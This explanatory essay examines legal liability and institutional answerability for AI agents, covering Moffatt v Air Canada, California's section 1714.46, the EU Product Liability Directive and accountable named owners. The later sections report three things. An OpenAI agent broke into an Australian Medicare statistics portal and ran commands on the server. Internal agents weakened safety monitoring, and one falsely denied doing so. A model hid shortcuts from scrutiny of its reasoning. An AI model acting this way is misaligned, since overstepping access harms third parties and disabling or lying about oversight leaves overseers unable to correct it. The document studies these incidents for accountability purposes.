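An early Canadian case shows what can happen when a company tries to avoid responsibility for its software. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. The chatbot replied that customers could apply for the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The reply linked to another page of the website, which ruled out applications after travel. Air Canada relied on that page to refuse a refund.

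In *Moffatt v Air Canada* (2024), the airline argued before British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". It held that the chatbot was part of Air Canada's website. It also found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot's answers accurate, and that Moffatt had reasonably relied on them. The tribunal held Air Canada liable for negligent misrepresentation and ordered it to pay C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

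The decision doesn't bind other courts, and it concerned advice, not a payment or a purchase. Its reasoning still seems sound. The airline's argument would have been weak even if a human representative had given the advice, since companies are often liable for what their staff tell customers. English law would probably lead to the same result. According to Whittaker, a business that presents a chatbot as communicating on its behalf will generally be liable for negligent misrepresentation.

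### California's section 1714.46

California has since banned a similar argument by statute. Under *Civil Code section 1714.46*, in force since January 2026, defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly harmed the plaintiff may not argue that the system "autonomously caused the harm".

The section does not create a new kind of liability, so the plaintiff still has to prove negligence or another cause of action. The defendant can still bring evidence about causation, foreseeability and the comparative fault of "any other person or entity". It will be difficult to separate these permitted arguments from the banned one.

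Suppose an agent deletes a customer's files. The company that ran it can't avoid liability by arguing that the agent made its own decision. It can argue that a disk failure would have destroyed the files anyway, which is an argument about causation, or that a year of careful testing gave no hint that the agent would delete anything. The testing argument relies on the agent's unpredictability, as the banned defence does, but it concerns what the company could have known. One way to tell them apart is to ask whether the argument would also make sense for ordinary software, as the testing argument would.

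The words "or entity" could cause another dispute. A defendant might argue that the agent is an entity and ask a jury to assign it 60% of the fault, a share the plaintiff could not recover from anyone. This would defeat the purpose of the section, so courts will probably take "entity" to mean companies and other organisations. Many deployers will still blame their vendors, which that reading allows.

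The section may not change the result of many cases, because *Moffatt* suggests that courts would have rejected the banned defence anyway. But it means plaintiffs don't have to argue the point.

### Proving it on the balance of probabilities

In a civil case the claimant must normally prove each fact on the balance of probabilities, meaning that it is more likely than not. This usually makes the result all or nothing. In *Hotson v East Berkshire Area Health Authority* (1987), a hospital was slow to diagnose a boy's hip injury. The trial judge found a 25% chance that prompt treatment would have saved him from permanent disability. The House of Lords awarded him nothing for that lost chance, because he would probably have been disabled anyway.

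The same rule would apply to evidence from rerunning an AI agent. In the earlier example, the current model paid the fraudster in 90 of 100 reruns and the older version in 60, so there was a one-in-three chance that the payment would not have happened without the change of model. A claimant who blamed that change would lose. If the older version had paid in only 40 reruns, the chance would be (90 − 40)/90, or about 56%, and the claimant could recover the whole loss.

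The result changes at 45 reruns, where the new model exactly doubles the risk. With only 100 reruns of each version, chance could easily move the estimate across that threshold. English judges are also wary of deciding what happened in a particular case from statistics alone.

### Material contribution

The but-for test can also fail when several parties contribute to one harm. Suppose a payment system gives each new bank account a fraud score and stops payments to any account that scores 60 or more. A fraudster's account should score 90, but three data suppliers each make a careless error that lowers the score by 20 points. The account scores 30 and the payment goes through.

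If any one of these errors had been corrected, the account would have scored 50 and the money would still have been lost, so no single error was necessary for the loss. No single error was sufficient either, because one error alone would have left the score at 70. Each of the three suppliers could say that the loss would have happened without its error.

English courts don't always accept this answer. Mishcon de Reya describes a principle that applies when several parties each broke a duty of care and contributed to a single harm, though no contribution was necessary or sufficient by itself. The claimant may need to show only that a party "materially contributed to the damage". Courts already use the principle in industrial disease and clinical negligence cases, and the Supreme Court has recently endorsed it more generally. The taskforce sees no reason in principle why it could not apply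 to AI. All three suppliers would also pass the NESS test, but the legal principle is narrower because it requires each to have broken a duty.

In a few cases, courts have gone further and accepted proof that the defendant materially increased the risk of harm. Whittaker lists this rule, the *Fairchild* exception, among the tools that could help with AI. It began with claims by workers who developed cancer after several employers had exposed them to asbestos, and courts have kept it narrow.

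A criminal's involvement can defeat a claim even if the defendant's carelessness passes the but-for test. According to Legal IT Insider's *AI liability clarified?*, misuse of AI by an independent bad actor breaks the chain of causation. Whittaker mentions an exception for AI that was obviously dangerous. The rule is also different for someone who had a duty to keep criminals out. In *Stansbie v Troman* (1948), a decorator left his customer's house unlocked while he went out for wallpaper, and a thief stole her jewellery. The Court of Appeal held the decorator liable because he should have locked the door to keep thieves out.

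### The European Union's Product Liability Directive

Product liability can let claimants succeed without proving carelessness, but in England it probably doesn't cover software alone. The Consumer Protection Act 1987 does apply to AI inside a robot or another physical product. The Law Commission, which advises on law reform, plans to review this limit.

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) has removed it by defining software as a product. The directive applies to products that come onto the market or into service after 8 December 2026. Before a correction in May 2026, the original wording covered only products from after 9 December. The old directive, from 1985, covers only products from before 9 December, so neither law would have covered a product launched on that date.

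Suppose the vendor launches a new agent in January 2027 that orders medicines for hospitals and checks their strength. An update switches off the check. The agent orders vials that are ten times too strong, a nurse fails to notice, and a patient's kidneys are damaged. Under the directive, the patient must prove that the product was defective, that she suffered damage, and that the defect caused it. She doesn't have to prove that anyone was careless.

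The vendor can be liable as a manufacturer because it developed the agent, and would also count as one if it had only put its name on somebody else's. The model's developer can be liable as the maker of a component, but only if a defect in the model made the agent defective. If a manufacturer is based outside the EU, the patient can also claim from the importer or the manufacturer's authorised representative. If there is neither, she can claim from the company that stored or shipped the product.

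If she can't identify any of these parties within the EU, she can ask a distributor to name one. A distributor that doesn't do so within a month becomes liable. Anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the manufacturer's control and then supplies it also counts as a manufacturer. The directive doesn't apply to free and open-source software developed or supplied outside commercial activity. If several parties are liable, the patient can recover the full amount from any of them.

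A product is defective if it doesn't provide the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider any ability the product has to keep learning after launch and, if it was meant to prevent damage, whether it failed to do so. The second factor would help a claimant who claims that a safety check failed.

The vendor holds most of the evidence about the update. Once the patient has made her claim plausible, a court can order the vendor to disclose what is necessary and proportionate, with protection for trade secrets. It can also require the vendor to present the evidence in a form that is easy to understand, which the patient could reasonably request if she received ten thousand pages of unexplained agent logs. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) warns companies that they may have to compile and organise evidence as well as hand over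 existing documents.

**Presumptions.** The directive also lets courts presume some of what a claimant would otherwise have to prove, though the defendant can always bring evidence against the presumption.

| What has happened or what the claimant shows | What the court presumes |
|---|---|
| The defendant failed to disclose evidence as required | Defect |
| The product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of damage | Defect |
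| An obvious malfunction in ordinary or foreseeable use caused the damage | Defect |
| The product was defective, and the damage is typical of that defect | Causation |
| Proof is excessively difficult, for example because the technology is complex, and a defect or causal link is likely | Defect, causation or both |

The last presumption makes more difference in countries such as Germany, where a judge ordinarily has to be convinced that a fact is true. In England, a claimant who shows that something is likely has normally proved it already, so the presumption may add little.

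**Defences.** A manufacturer can escape liability by proving that the defect probably didn't exist when the product came onto the market. The vendor can't use this defence, because it doesn't apply to defects that come from software updates under the manufacturer's control. It also doesn't apply if the manufacturer failed to supply an update needed for safety.

Another defence covers defects that nobody could have discovered with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. It wouldn't help the vendor, since a simple test would have shown that the check was off. A developer might have more success with it if its model had a flaw that no known test could reveal.

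Fault by a third party, such as the nurse, doesn't reduce the vendor's liability to the patient, though the patient's own fault would. The vendor's contract with the hospital can't limit that liability either.

**Time limits.** The patient has three years to sue from when she knew, or should have known, about the damage, the defect and the party to sue. She must also sue within ten years of the product's launch, or 25 if the injury was slow to appear. For this agent, the ten years would end in January 2037. If the vendor substantially modified it, they would run from the release of the modified version instead.

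### Late and uneven national laws

Member states have to write the directive into national law by 9 December 2026, and many are likely to be late. By Reed Smith's count in late summer, only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished. Another twelve had draft laws, and seven had taken first steps. Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no known public progress.

Germany's parliament has since passed its law, according to *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026), an October press release from the governing coalition. The new rules take effect there on 9 December (Nicolas, 2026, *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*).

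Delay matters because a directive doesn't normally give one private party rights against another until national law implements it. A patient in a country that missed the deadline generally couldn't sue the vendor under the directive. She could ask the court to interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as possible, and she might be able to claim compensation from the state for its delay.

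National laws will also differ. Finland will not allow the defence for undiscoverable defects, while Germany will keep it except for genetic engineering products. Finland and Sweden have proposed an easier test than "excessive difficulties" for the last presumption in the table. Reed Smith doubts whether the directive permits this, since it generally forbids stricter or more lenient national rules.

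### What the directive leaves out

The directive covers only damage suffered by human beings. This includes death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damaged property and lost or corrupted data. It excludes property used only for professional purposes and data used for professional purposes. Lost money counts only if it results from damage that the directive covers. A patient can therefore claim wages lost because of her injury, but someone whose agent pays a fraudster can't claim the payment.

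A second directive might have helped with such losses. The AI Liability Directive, which the European Commission proposed in 2022 and withdrew in 2025, would have made fault-based claims easier to prove, including claims by businesses. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for new liability rules in October 2026. A centre-right member replied that the EU's AI Act already provides a full rulebook. This reply is weak on compensation, because the AI Act sets safety duties and fines but gives victims no right to damages.

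### Why criminal liability asks for more

For most serious crimes, the prosecution must prove a guilty act and a guilty mind beyond reasonable doubt. It would be no defence for the fraudster that only software read the forged notices, because under England's Fraud Act 2006 a false statement can count even if it goes to a system that responds without human involvement.

The vendor would be much harder to convict. Carelessness is not usually a crime unless someone dies or a statute makes it one. And if, again, an engineer and a support worker each knew only half of what made the update dangerous, English courts wouldn't generally combine their knowledge to find that the company had a guilty mind.

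Since 2023 a company can be guilty of an economic crime that a senior manager commits while acting within their authority, but a manager must still have committed the crime. An AI agent can't be that manager because it is not a person. So if an agent does something harmful that no human intended, there may be a civil claim but no crime, unless a statute has removed the need for a guilty mind.

### Limited legal personality for AI agents

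A legislature could avoid some of these problems by making AI agents legal persons. Legal persons don't have to be human or conscious. Companies are legal persons that can own property and defend lawsuits, and in 2017 New Zealand gave legal personality to the Whanganui River. That year the European Parliament also asked the European Commission to consider a status of "electronic persons" for the most sophisticated robots, which would be responsible for making good any damage they caused. The Law Commission of England and Wales raised the idea again in a 2025 discussion paper.

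Supporters of legal personhood for AI agents usually propose a limited status. The agent could hold a fund, make contracts and be sued, but it would have no vote or right to life. A victim could claim from the fund even if no human had been careless or the vendor no longer existed. This status might also make vicarious liability possible, because an agent that was a legal person could commit a tort, and its deployer might then have to pay for it as an employer does for an employee's tort.

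The main objection to treating AI agents as legal persons is that people would use them to avoid liability, as Joanna Bryson, Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant argued in 2017. Suppose an agent with a fund of €10,000 causes a stranger to lose €48,000. If the owner isn't liable, the stranger bears €38,000 of the loss, and the owner had little reason to prevent it. If the owner is also liable, the stranger recovers everything, but most of the money comes from the owner. There are also practical problems, such as deciding whether an agent running as thousands of copies is one person with one fund.

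Simpler rules could bring most of the benefits of giving AI agents legal personality. A statute could make deployers liable for their agents' acts as if the agents were employees, and could require them to carry insurance, as many countries do for drivers. In 2019 an expert group advising the European Commission concluded that liability law didn't need to give autonomous systems legal personality.

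Legal personality would be most useful for an agent that nobody owned or controlled any longer, because there would be no deployer to sue. But someone would have had to pay into the agent's fund earlier, and could have bought insurance instead. The case against legal personality is stronger for agents that companies deploy and control.

### Who could sue whom over the €48,000

Assume that English law governs the clinic's contracts and its claims in negligence, and that the money was meant to settle a supplier's invoice.

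| Claim | What the claimant must prove | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier against clinic, for the price | The invoice was due and the clinic never paid the supplier | Little, unless the supplier had agreed to the new bank details |
| Clinic against fraudster, for deceit | The fraudster lied to obtain the money, and the clinic lost it | Finding the fraudster and the money |
| Clinic against vendor, in contract | The vendor broke a term, and this caused the loss | The wording of the contract and any cap on damages |
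| Clinic against developer, in negligence | Duty, carelessness and foreseeable loss | The loss is purely economic, and the model was general-purpose |
| Clinic against vendor or developer, under national law based on the EU directive | Defect, damage and causation | The clinic is not a natural person, and the directive doesn't cover this kind of loss |

The clinic's best realistic claim is against the vendor. If the vendor promised that the agent would never pay into a changed account without a check, the payment itself proves the breach. If the vendor blames the fraudster's intervention, the clinic can rely on *Stansbie v Troman*.

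If the vendor promised only reasonable care, the clinic must prove that the vendor was careless with the update. The vendor could also argue contributory negligence, a partial defence that reduces damages when claimants share the blame for their own loss. Mishcon de Reya gives the example of a driver who follows an AI system's route that they know is hazardous. If a court found the clinic 25% to blame for letting first payments to new accounts go through unseen, its damages would fall from €48,000 to €36,000. English courts don't make this reduction when the defendant broke an absolute promise, so with such a promise in the contract the clinic could recover the full €48,000.

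A cap on damages could matter even more. If the vendor's standard terms limit damages to a year's fees, and the clinic pays €6,000 a year, the clinic will recover at most €6,000 under either version of the promise. English courts can refuse to enforce an unreasonable cap in standard terms, but they often uphold caps between businesses. Even without a cap, the clinic can collect from a small vendor only what the vendor or its insurer can pay.

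The developer has more money, but the clinic's claim against it is weak. The clinic has no contract with the developer, which probably never took on responsibility for the clinic's payments. The claim would be stronger if the developer had told the clinic directly that the model could safely approve changes of bank details. The clinic could then argue that the developer had taken on responsibility for that advice, but it would still have to show that it reasonably relied on the advice and suffered the loss as a result.

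## Institutional answerability: roles, regulators and named owners

Even if the clinic recovers all the money from the vendor, its auditor can still ask how €48,000 left the account without anyone checking. The auditor doesn't need a cause of action, and the employee who has to reply can't object that nobody has proved a breach of duty. Employees, companies and government departments owe such answers because of the positions they hold.

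### Actors and forums

The Dutch political scientist Mark Bovens gave the best-known account of this relationship in 2007. In his account, an actor must explain and justify its conduct to a forum. The forum can ask questions and pass judgment, and the actor may face consequences.

Under this definition, a company that publishes a safety report on its website has been open, but it has no forum if nobody can make it answer questions. The consequences need only be possible, so a committee that accepts an explanation has still held the speaker to account.

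Cranefield and Oren (2026), in *Designing for Accountable Agents*, survey this literature and borrow a three-phase division from another political scientist, Thomas Schillemans. In the information phase, the clinic's finance director would send the auditor a report on the payment. In the debating phase, the auditor would ask why nobody reviews payments below €50,000, and the director would defend the limit or admit it was too high. In the judgment phase, the auditor would reach a conclusion and perhaps report a weakness to the clinic's board.

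Some forums can carry out only part of this process. Jonathan Fox, whose work Cranefield and Oren also discuss, distinguishes the capacities to obtain information, to demand explanations, and to impose sanctions or compensation. He calls accountability soft when a forum can demand answers but can do nothing about bad ones, and hard when it can also impose sanctions.

An auditor or regulator can also act earlier than most courts. It can question a clinic about an agent that has never lost any money, to check whether the controls are adequate. Bovens thought that accountability serves to control those in power, prevent concentrations of power and help organisations learn. For example, a public inquiry into one clinic's mistake can prompt many others to check their own settings.

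### Authority in place of capacity

In 2016 the legal scholar Peter Cane argued that responsibility in public institutions rests on the authority and power that come with a role, not on the physical and mental capacities of the person who holds it. In Hart's example of the sea captain, by contrast, doctors had to decide whether the captain's mind was sound enough for others to hold him responsible.

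A health minister may be unable to understand the computer system her department is buying, but she still has to answer to parliament for it, because she can approve or cancel the purchase and give orders to the officials who run it. Cane points out that doing one's best may not be enough in such a role, and that ministers happily take credit for things other people did in their name.

A British scandal of 1954 shows how a role can make someone answerable for acts they neither caused nor foresaw. Officials had mishandled a family's attempt to get back farmland at Crichel Down, which the state had taken before the war for bombing practice. The agriculture minister, Sir Thomas Dugdale, resigned. The Home Secretary, Sir David Maxwell Fyfe, then told the House of Commons that a minister need not defend an official for wrongdoing the minister did not know about and disapproves of, but must still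 tell Parliament what happened.

The minister owes this because of the powers of her office, whatever her part in causing the failure. She can question officials, demand their files and change how they work. Parliament has no such authority over individual officials, so without her it might never learn what went wrong or see anyone correct it.

One could object that it is unfair to make people answer for what they could not have prevented. The usual reply, that answering is different from taking the blame, is true but incomplete, because Dugdale lost his job. It was fairer to make him answer because he had accepted the office and had real power over the officials. Someone who had neither accepted such a role nor held such power would have a much better complaint.

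### What frameworks ask of an owner

Singapore's government was early to apply this thinking to AI agents. On 22 January 2026 it released a framework that guides organisations on deploying agents responsibly, according to the digital development ministry's statement *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (MDDI, 2026). In *Singapore Issues Global First Agentic AI Model Governance Framework at Davos*, the law firm CMS describes it as a best-practice guide, which means a company does not break the law merely by ignoring it.

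Under Singapore's framework for agentic AI, organisations should limit an agent's powers before they deploy it, make humans "meaningfully accountable" for it, put technical controls in place, and help users use it responsibly. FutureCIO's *Singapore unveils new Model AI Governance Framework for agentic AI* says organisations should make humans accountable by "defining significant checkpoints at which human approval is required". Under the framework, organisations should also divide responsibilities among senior decision-makers, product teams, security staff and users.

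The emphasis is therefore more on decisions than on names in a register. An organisation could list an owner for every agent and still fall short if those owners never have anything to decide. The clinic had a checkpoint at €50,000 but none for changes of bank details.

British financial regulation goes further, because it is binding and applies to named individuals. Under the Senior Managers Regime, which has applied to banks since 2016, a regulator must approve each senior manager, and each has a written statement of responsibilities. If the bank breaks a rule in a manager's area, the regulator can act against that manager for failing to take the steps reasonably expected of someone in that position.

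The regulator has to prove that failure. In 2013 Parliament legislated to make managers prove that they had taken reasonable steps, but it dropped this requirement before any regulator could use it. The dispute was much like the one over strict answerability in criminal law.

The regime has no separate role for AI. The Financial Conduct Authority said in 2024 that a bank's chief operations officer is usually responsible for its technology, and the head of a business that uses an agent may also have to answer for it.

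A case that did not involve AI shows what reasonable steps can include. In 2018 the British bank TSB moved its customers to a new computer platform run by a sister company, and many of them lost access to their accounts. In 2023 the Prudential Regulation Authority fined Carlos Abarca, the bank's former chief information officer, £81,620 under a similar test in its conduct rules. It found that he had not done enough to ensure the bank supervised its supplier properly, and had relied too readily on the supplier's assurance that it was ready. A clinic that trusts its vendor's word that a check is running would face similar criticism.

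### Evidence that someone owns an agent

An owner's name in a register proves very little by itself, because someone may have entered it only because the field was compulsory. To show that a person answers for an agent, an organisation needs evidence of four things.

| What the organisation must show | Useful evidence | Common failure |
|---|---|---|
| The role exists in writing | A job description or statement that names the agent and lists the owner's duties | A name in a register, with no duties attached |
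| The holder accepted it | A signed or e-mailed acceptance, after the holder had seen the duties and powers | The register copies the name of whoever ordered the software |
| The holder could stop or change the agent | Working access to the controls, and a recent test of them | Only the vendor can pause the agent |
| The holder used that power | Records of pauses, refused updates, changed limits and reviews | Hundreds of approvals and no sign that anyone read them |

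Acceptance matters because a person who never agreed to a role had no chance to point out that it was impossible. Cranefield and Oren describe rules proposed by Baldoni and colleagues, under which a software agent may join an organisation only after learning what powers its role carries, and is accountable only for goals it has explicitly accepted. The agent may also declare what resources it needs. Human owners should have at least the same protections. An employee asked to take responsibility for a purchasing agent, for example, should be able to accept on the condition that someone sends her the vendor's update notes.

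The clinic could easily test the third item by asking the owner to pause the agent on an ordinary afternoon and timing how long it takes. If the owner has to call the vendor and wait two hours, an agent that makes 30 payments an hour will make another 60 before it stops.

Records of use are harder to interpret. Suppose an owner has approved 1,200 payments and refused none. The agent may have been right every time, or the owner may have clicked "approve" without looking. The clinic could find out by slipping a few obviously wrong payments into the queue, with the bank connection switched off, and counting how many the owner refuses.

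### The Medicare breach

On 19 June 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government web portal for statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. Some accounts give the date as 18 June, which it still was in San Francisco. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what happened next, using almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government released to parliament in November.

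OpenAI was running the agent internally, without the usual safeguards of its public models, and had asked it to research medical spending. The agent tried and failed to obtain non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then retrieved both public and non-public data from the portal, which belongs to the agency Services Australia.

| Date in 2026 | Who knew, or who answered | Days after the breach |
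|---|---|---|
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team had documented the breach, after a review of old runs | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI e-mailed an address that Services Australia keeps for security tips from the public | 83 |
| 11 September | Security staff at Services Australia found the e-mail in a daily sweep of the inbox | 84 |
| 15 September | They confirmed that the portal had a weakness | 88 |
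| About 19 September | The prime minister's office, the National Cyber Security Coordinator and the AI Safety Institute learned of it | 92 |
| 24 September | The prime minister criticised OpenAI in public | 97 |
| 28 September | OpenAI published an apology | 101 |
| 6 October | An OpenAI executive answered questions from a parliamentary committee | 109 |

OpenAI accounts for 83 of the 92 days before the prime minister's office knew of the breach. It took up to 54 days to find it and then waited at least 29 more to report it. The government accounts for the other nine days.

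OpenAI's first account was quite detailed. According to the e-mail, the model had found a way to run instructions on the server through the public interface, without a password. The model had read parts of the program files and settings, listed other files, and created and read back a small test file. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the model reached patient records or personal information, and it offered a briefing and supporting evidence.

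But the e-mail went to people who could repair the server and had no authority to judge OpenAI. In Bovens's terms, OpenAI had supplied information, but not to the right forum. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, more or less conceded this to the committee. White quotes him in *OpenAI outlines updated safety measures in response to Australia Medicare portal breach* as saying that people at the company had thought of the breach as "a technical situation" and wanted to contact their technical counterparts. Looking back, he thought telling government officials directly would have been more appropriate.

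Prime Minister Anthony Albanese had already complained that OpenAI took too long to reveal the breach, as ABC News' *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026) reported. OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) apologised for the unauthorised access and for the company's handling of the response. Kwon repeated the apology in Sydney and told the committee that OpenAI would now report such incidents immediately.

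Australian officials seem to have had few ways of forcing OpenAI to give them any of this information sooner. The prime minister's department's *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident* recommends that the government consider "mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", which suggests that no clear duty of this kind applied in June. Services Australia had acknowledged a similar gap in plans it drew up in 2022. iTnews' *Services Australia may get powers to rein in data breach exposure* reported that the agency had no legal authority to make third parties share information about breaches affecting credentials it had issued. The AI agent apparently took no credentials in June, but Services Australia again depended on someone else's willingness to tell it.

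Parliament had a little more leverage. OpenAI and Anthropic declined to send executives to a Senate hearing planned for 1 October, citing short notice, and the Senate cancelled it. Five days later Kwon appeared before a joint committee, but OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, did not (Pearlman, 2026, *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*). An Australian committee can summon witnesses within the country, but it has little power to compel someone in California to appear.

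Greg Casar, an American congressman, had similar trouble with earlier incidents. He wrote to Altman in August 2026 to ask for the logs. In a second letter (Office of Rep. Casar, 2026), he called the company's reply "insufficient" and complained that it had not released the logs. A single member of Congress can ask for records, but only a committee or a chamber can issue a subpoena. This exchange barely qualified as soft accountability in Fox's sense.

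Australia's privacy commissioner, Carly Kind, sees the gap differently. According to White, she is concerned that AI companies calling for new rules may not know how far existing rules already cover them, especially in cybersecurity. She may be right about security duties in general, but a company's duty to keep its systems secure is not the same as a duty to tell a foreign agency within days that the company's agent has been inside the agency's server.

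PM&C's review found both the timing and the method of OpenAI's disclosure inadequate. It also criticised the government, whose procedures for cyber incidents worked well for malicious attacks but were not designed to recognise something this new. OpenAI was answering for its agent and its late notice, and the government for its own response. The review is probably more reliable about OpenAI, since PM&C is a department of the government it was assessing.

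The consequences for OpenAI have so far been mostly embarrassment and promises. The government plans AI safety legislation for 2027, and the breach has strengthened the case for it.

### Answering without knowing why

On 20 October 2026, OpenAI disclosed two more incidents. Agents inside the company had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring, and one of them then falsely denied doing so. OpenAI suggested that the agents might have been too persistent in finishing their tasks, but admitted that it had no satisfying explanation.

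OpenAI still answered for its agents. It could say what they did, how it found out and what it would change, and it took ownership of conduct it could not explain. None of this requires the reruns and comparisons needed to establish a cause. If companies had to answer only for behaviour they understood, they would have a good reason not to study their agents closely.

An admission of ignorance limits what a forum can conclude, but the forum can still ask further questions. If the neighbour whose steering failed says that the garage examined his car and found nothing, he has been honest about the cause. The owner of the dented car may believe him and still ask whether he should be driving his car. Similarly, a regulator could accept that OpenAI doesn't know why its agents weakened the monitoring, and then ask which explanations it has tested, whether the agents still have access to the monitoring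 settings, and when it expects to know more.

"We don't know" is also easier to accept after a first incident. A company that says it again after a third similar incident is answering for its decision to keep running the agents.

### The moral crumple zone

When nobody has a satisfying explanation, people tend to blame whoever was nearest. The American anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for this. A car's crumple zone protects the people inside by absorbing the force of a crash, while a person in a moral crumple zone protects the technology and its makers by absorbing the blame.

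One of her examples is the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A valve had stuck open, but the operators thought it had closed because of a light on the control panel, which showed only that the system had sent the signal to close it. Another is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed 228 people. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the crew suddenly had to fly by hand in conditions they had rarely practised. In both cases people made serious mistakes, but the system's designers had made such mistakes likely.

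Porter and colleagues saw the Uber safety driver as a "liability sink", an idea that overlaps with Elish's but concerns only legal consequences. Elish's also covers blame in newspapers, official reports and the workplace, where an employee can lose a career without going to court.

Naming an agent's owner in advance can protect people from unfair blame. Without an owner, investigators may focus on the clerk who happened to be logged in. With one, the clerk can point to somebody more senior who accepted the role and had the power to change things. The British regime was meant to offer this protection by making it harder for executives to let junior staff take the blame.

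A badly designed role does the opposite. Suppose a company makes one employee the owner of 40 agents that each send her 50 approval requests a day. Working eight hours without a break, she has about 14 seconds for each of the 2,000 decisions. The company can point to a human checkpoint at every important step, and when a bad payment gets through, her approval will be in the log. The design of the role would make her a crumple zone, blamed for errors she had little time to catch, and would not meet the standard set by the word "meaningfully" in Singapore's framework.

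A named owner's answerability depends mostly on having the power to stop or change the agent, the third item in the table of evidence, and the time and information to use it. Carlos Abarca had that power at TSB, as a senior executive with a staff and a budget. It also matters whether others besides the owner are held to account. Regulators had already fined TSB itself £48.65 million before they fined Abarca, but in Arizona the safety driver was the only one prosecuted.

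An owner without enough power can still usefully tell a forum that she lacked it. If she can produce an e-mail in which she asked for fewer agents or a deputy, the person who refused should answer next.

### Agents that give accounts

Cranefield and Oren ask whether agents could do some of the answering themselves. They want software agents that keep records in case someone questions them later, explain what they did on request, and demand explanations from one another.

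They illustrate the idea with robots in an earthquake zone. One robot delivers urgent supplies hours late, and the human operator asks why. It had made way for a rescue robot and then met an obstacle missing from its map. The operator asks why it had not requested a new mapping flight. The robot replies that its rules allow this only when the map is at least a day old, and its map was two hours old. The operator lowers the limit to one hour and tells the mapping drones to postpone maintenance so they can fly more often. A few days later, several drones stop working. A supervisor investigates and finds that the operator had not consulted a maintenance technician.

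The example supports the proposal well, because a quick exchange uncovers a bad rule that nobody had thought about and the inquiry extends beyond the machines. It also shows that a forum's remedy can cause the next failure.

Cranefield and Oren present this as a research agenda and acknowledge that much is missing. Nobody has settled what an agent should record, since the people who question it later may need information it left out as irrelevant. A complete record would be too long for a person to read, and a summary might leave out what matters. Agents also need some standard of good practice, or they could excuse any failure as bad luck. Each inquiry also tends to add another rule, and the accumulated rules eventually slow the system down.

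A more basic problem is that agents built on language models give unreliable reasons for what they do, whereas the delivery robot can report the explicit rule it applied. One of OpenAI's agents gave a false account of what it had done. Cranefield and Oren expect a rational agent to work harder at tasks it has to answer for, to avoid sanctions. The same incentive would also encourage it to give accounts that sound good. When Google accidentally penalised a model for what it wrote in its reasoning, the model became more likely to take shortcuts without mentioning them.

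If, as Cane argues, institutional responsibility rests on authority and power rather than mental capacity, an institution could apparently give an agent a role and make it answerable. For example, a clinic could authorise a supervising agent to pause the purchasing agent, and require the supervising agent to report to the auditor each month.

Such an agent could take part in the first two of Schillemans's phases, but not in the third. The auditor could lose its permissions, but this is closer to a repair than to a dismissal, unless losing a role is bad for the agent in some way that nobody has yet shown. It also couldn't compensate anyone or commit the clinic to a new policy. Its authority comes from people who can withdraw it at any time, and they would have to answer for having granted it. Accounts from agents are better treated as evidence for a forum to compare with the logs than as a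 substitute for a person who has to appear before it.

### The clinic's absent owner

The clinic's register lists an owner for the purchasing agent, but that is only part of the first item of evidence. The clinic would still have to show what the owner's duties were and that the owner had accepted them. It would also have to show that the owner, and not only the vendor, could pause the agent or refuse an update, because otherwise the owner was little more than a contact person.

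If a role is real, its duties belong to the post, so someone else must be able to carry them out while the holder is away. British banks have long had to plan for this, and the rules let a stand-in cover for an absent senior manager for up to 12 weeks without the regulator's approval. A clinic that uses an AI purchasing agent needs nothing so formal, but it does need a second person who can switch the agent off.

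When the owner returns from leave, the clinic can fairly ask whether anyone took over the agent and who was going to read the vendor's notes. The owner owes the clinic answers even though the leave made no difference to the payment, because answerability that comes with a role, unlike Kiener's moral answerability, doesn't require a contribution to the harm.

The answers may well show that someone else has to explain. If the owner had handed over to a deputy who agreed and had access to the controls, the deputy has to explain what happened to the update notes. If the owner had asked for a deputy and the finance director said that nobody was free, the director has to explain why the agent kept running. If the subject never came up, the owner and the director both have something to answer for, but the director probably has more because they could have required cover for every agent.

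The auditor won't wait for the owner to come back, so the clinic has to answer in the meantime. If nobody else there can say what the agent was allowed to do, the auditor can report that as a separate failing.

Whoever decided that payments under €50,000 needed no review should be the first to explain the €48,000. The owner's role does not make them a good person to blame for it.

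## What an assurance framework should claim under each sense

Suppose the clinic now wants to switch its purchasing agent back on. The auditor will agree only if the clinic writes an assurance case, which explains why it is reasonable to rely on a system. Most of the case will be about what the agent does, but some of it has to be about who answers for the agent.

### Claim, argument and evidence

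The clinic might claim that version 8 of the agent never pays into a changed bank account until a separate check has confirmed the change. Its evidence might be 500 forged test notices, all of which the check stopped. The clinic also has to explain why this evidence supports the claim. It might argue that the test notices resembled real forgeries, that it runs the version it tested, and that the check is still on. Even then, "never" is too strong, because 500 passes in a row can't rule out a failure rate of about 0.6%.

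If the clinic had written such a case before the fraud, the vendor's update would have broken the argument, because the test results would no longer have described the software the clinic was running. *Accountable partial understanding* (2026) explains why this is a general problem for AI agents. Traditional assurance cases assume a fairly stable system, stable evidence and changes that people manage, and agents challenge all three assumptions. The case should therefore track changed assumptions and events that invalidate a claim. For the clinic, any vendor update should suspend the claim until someone repeats the tests.

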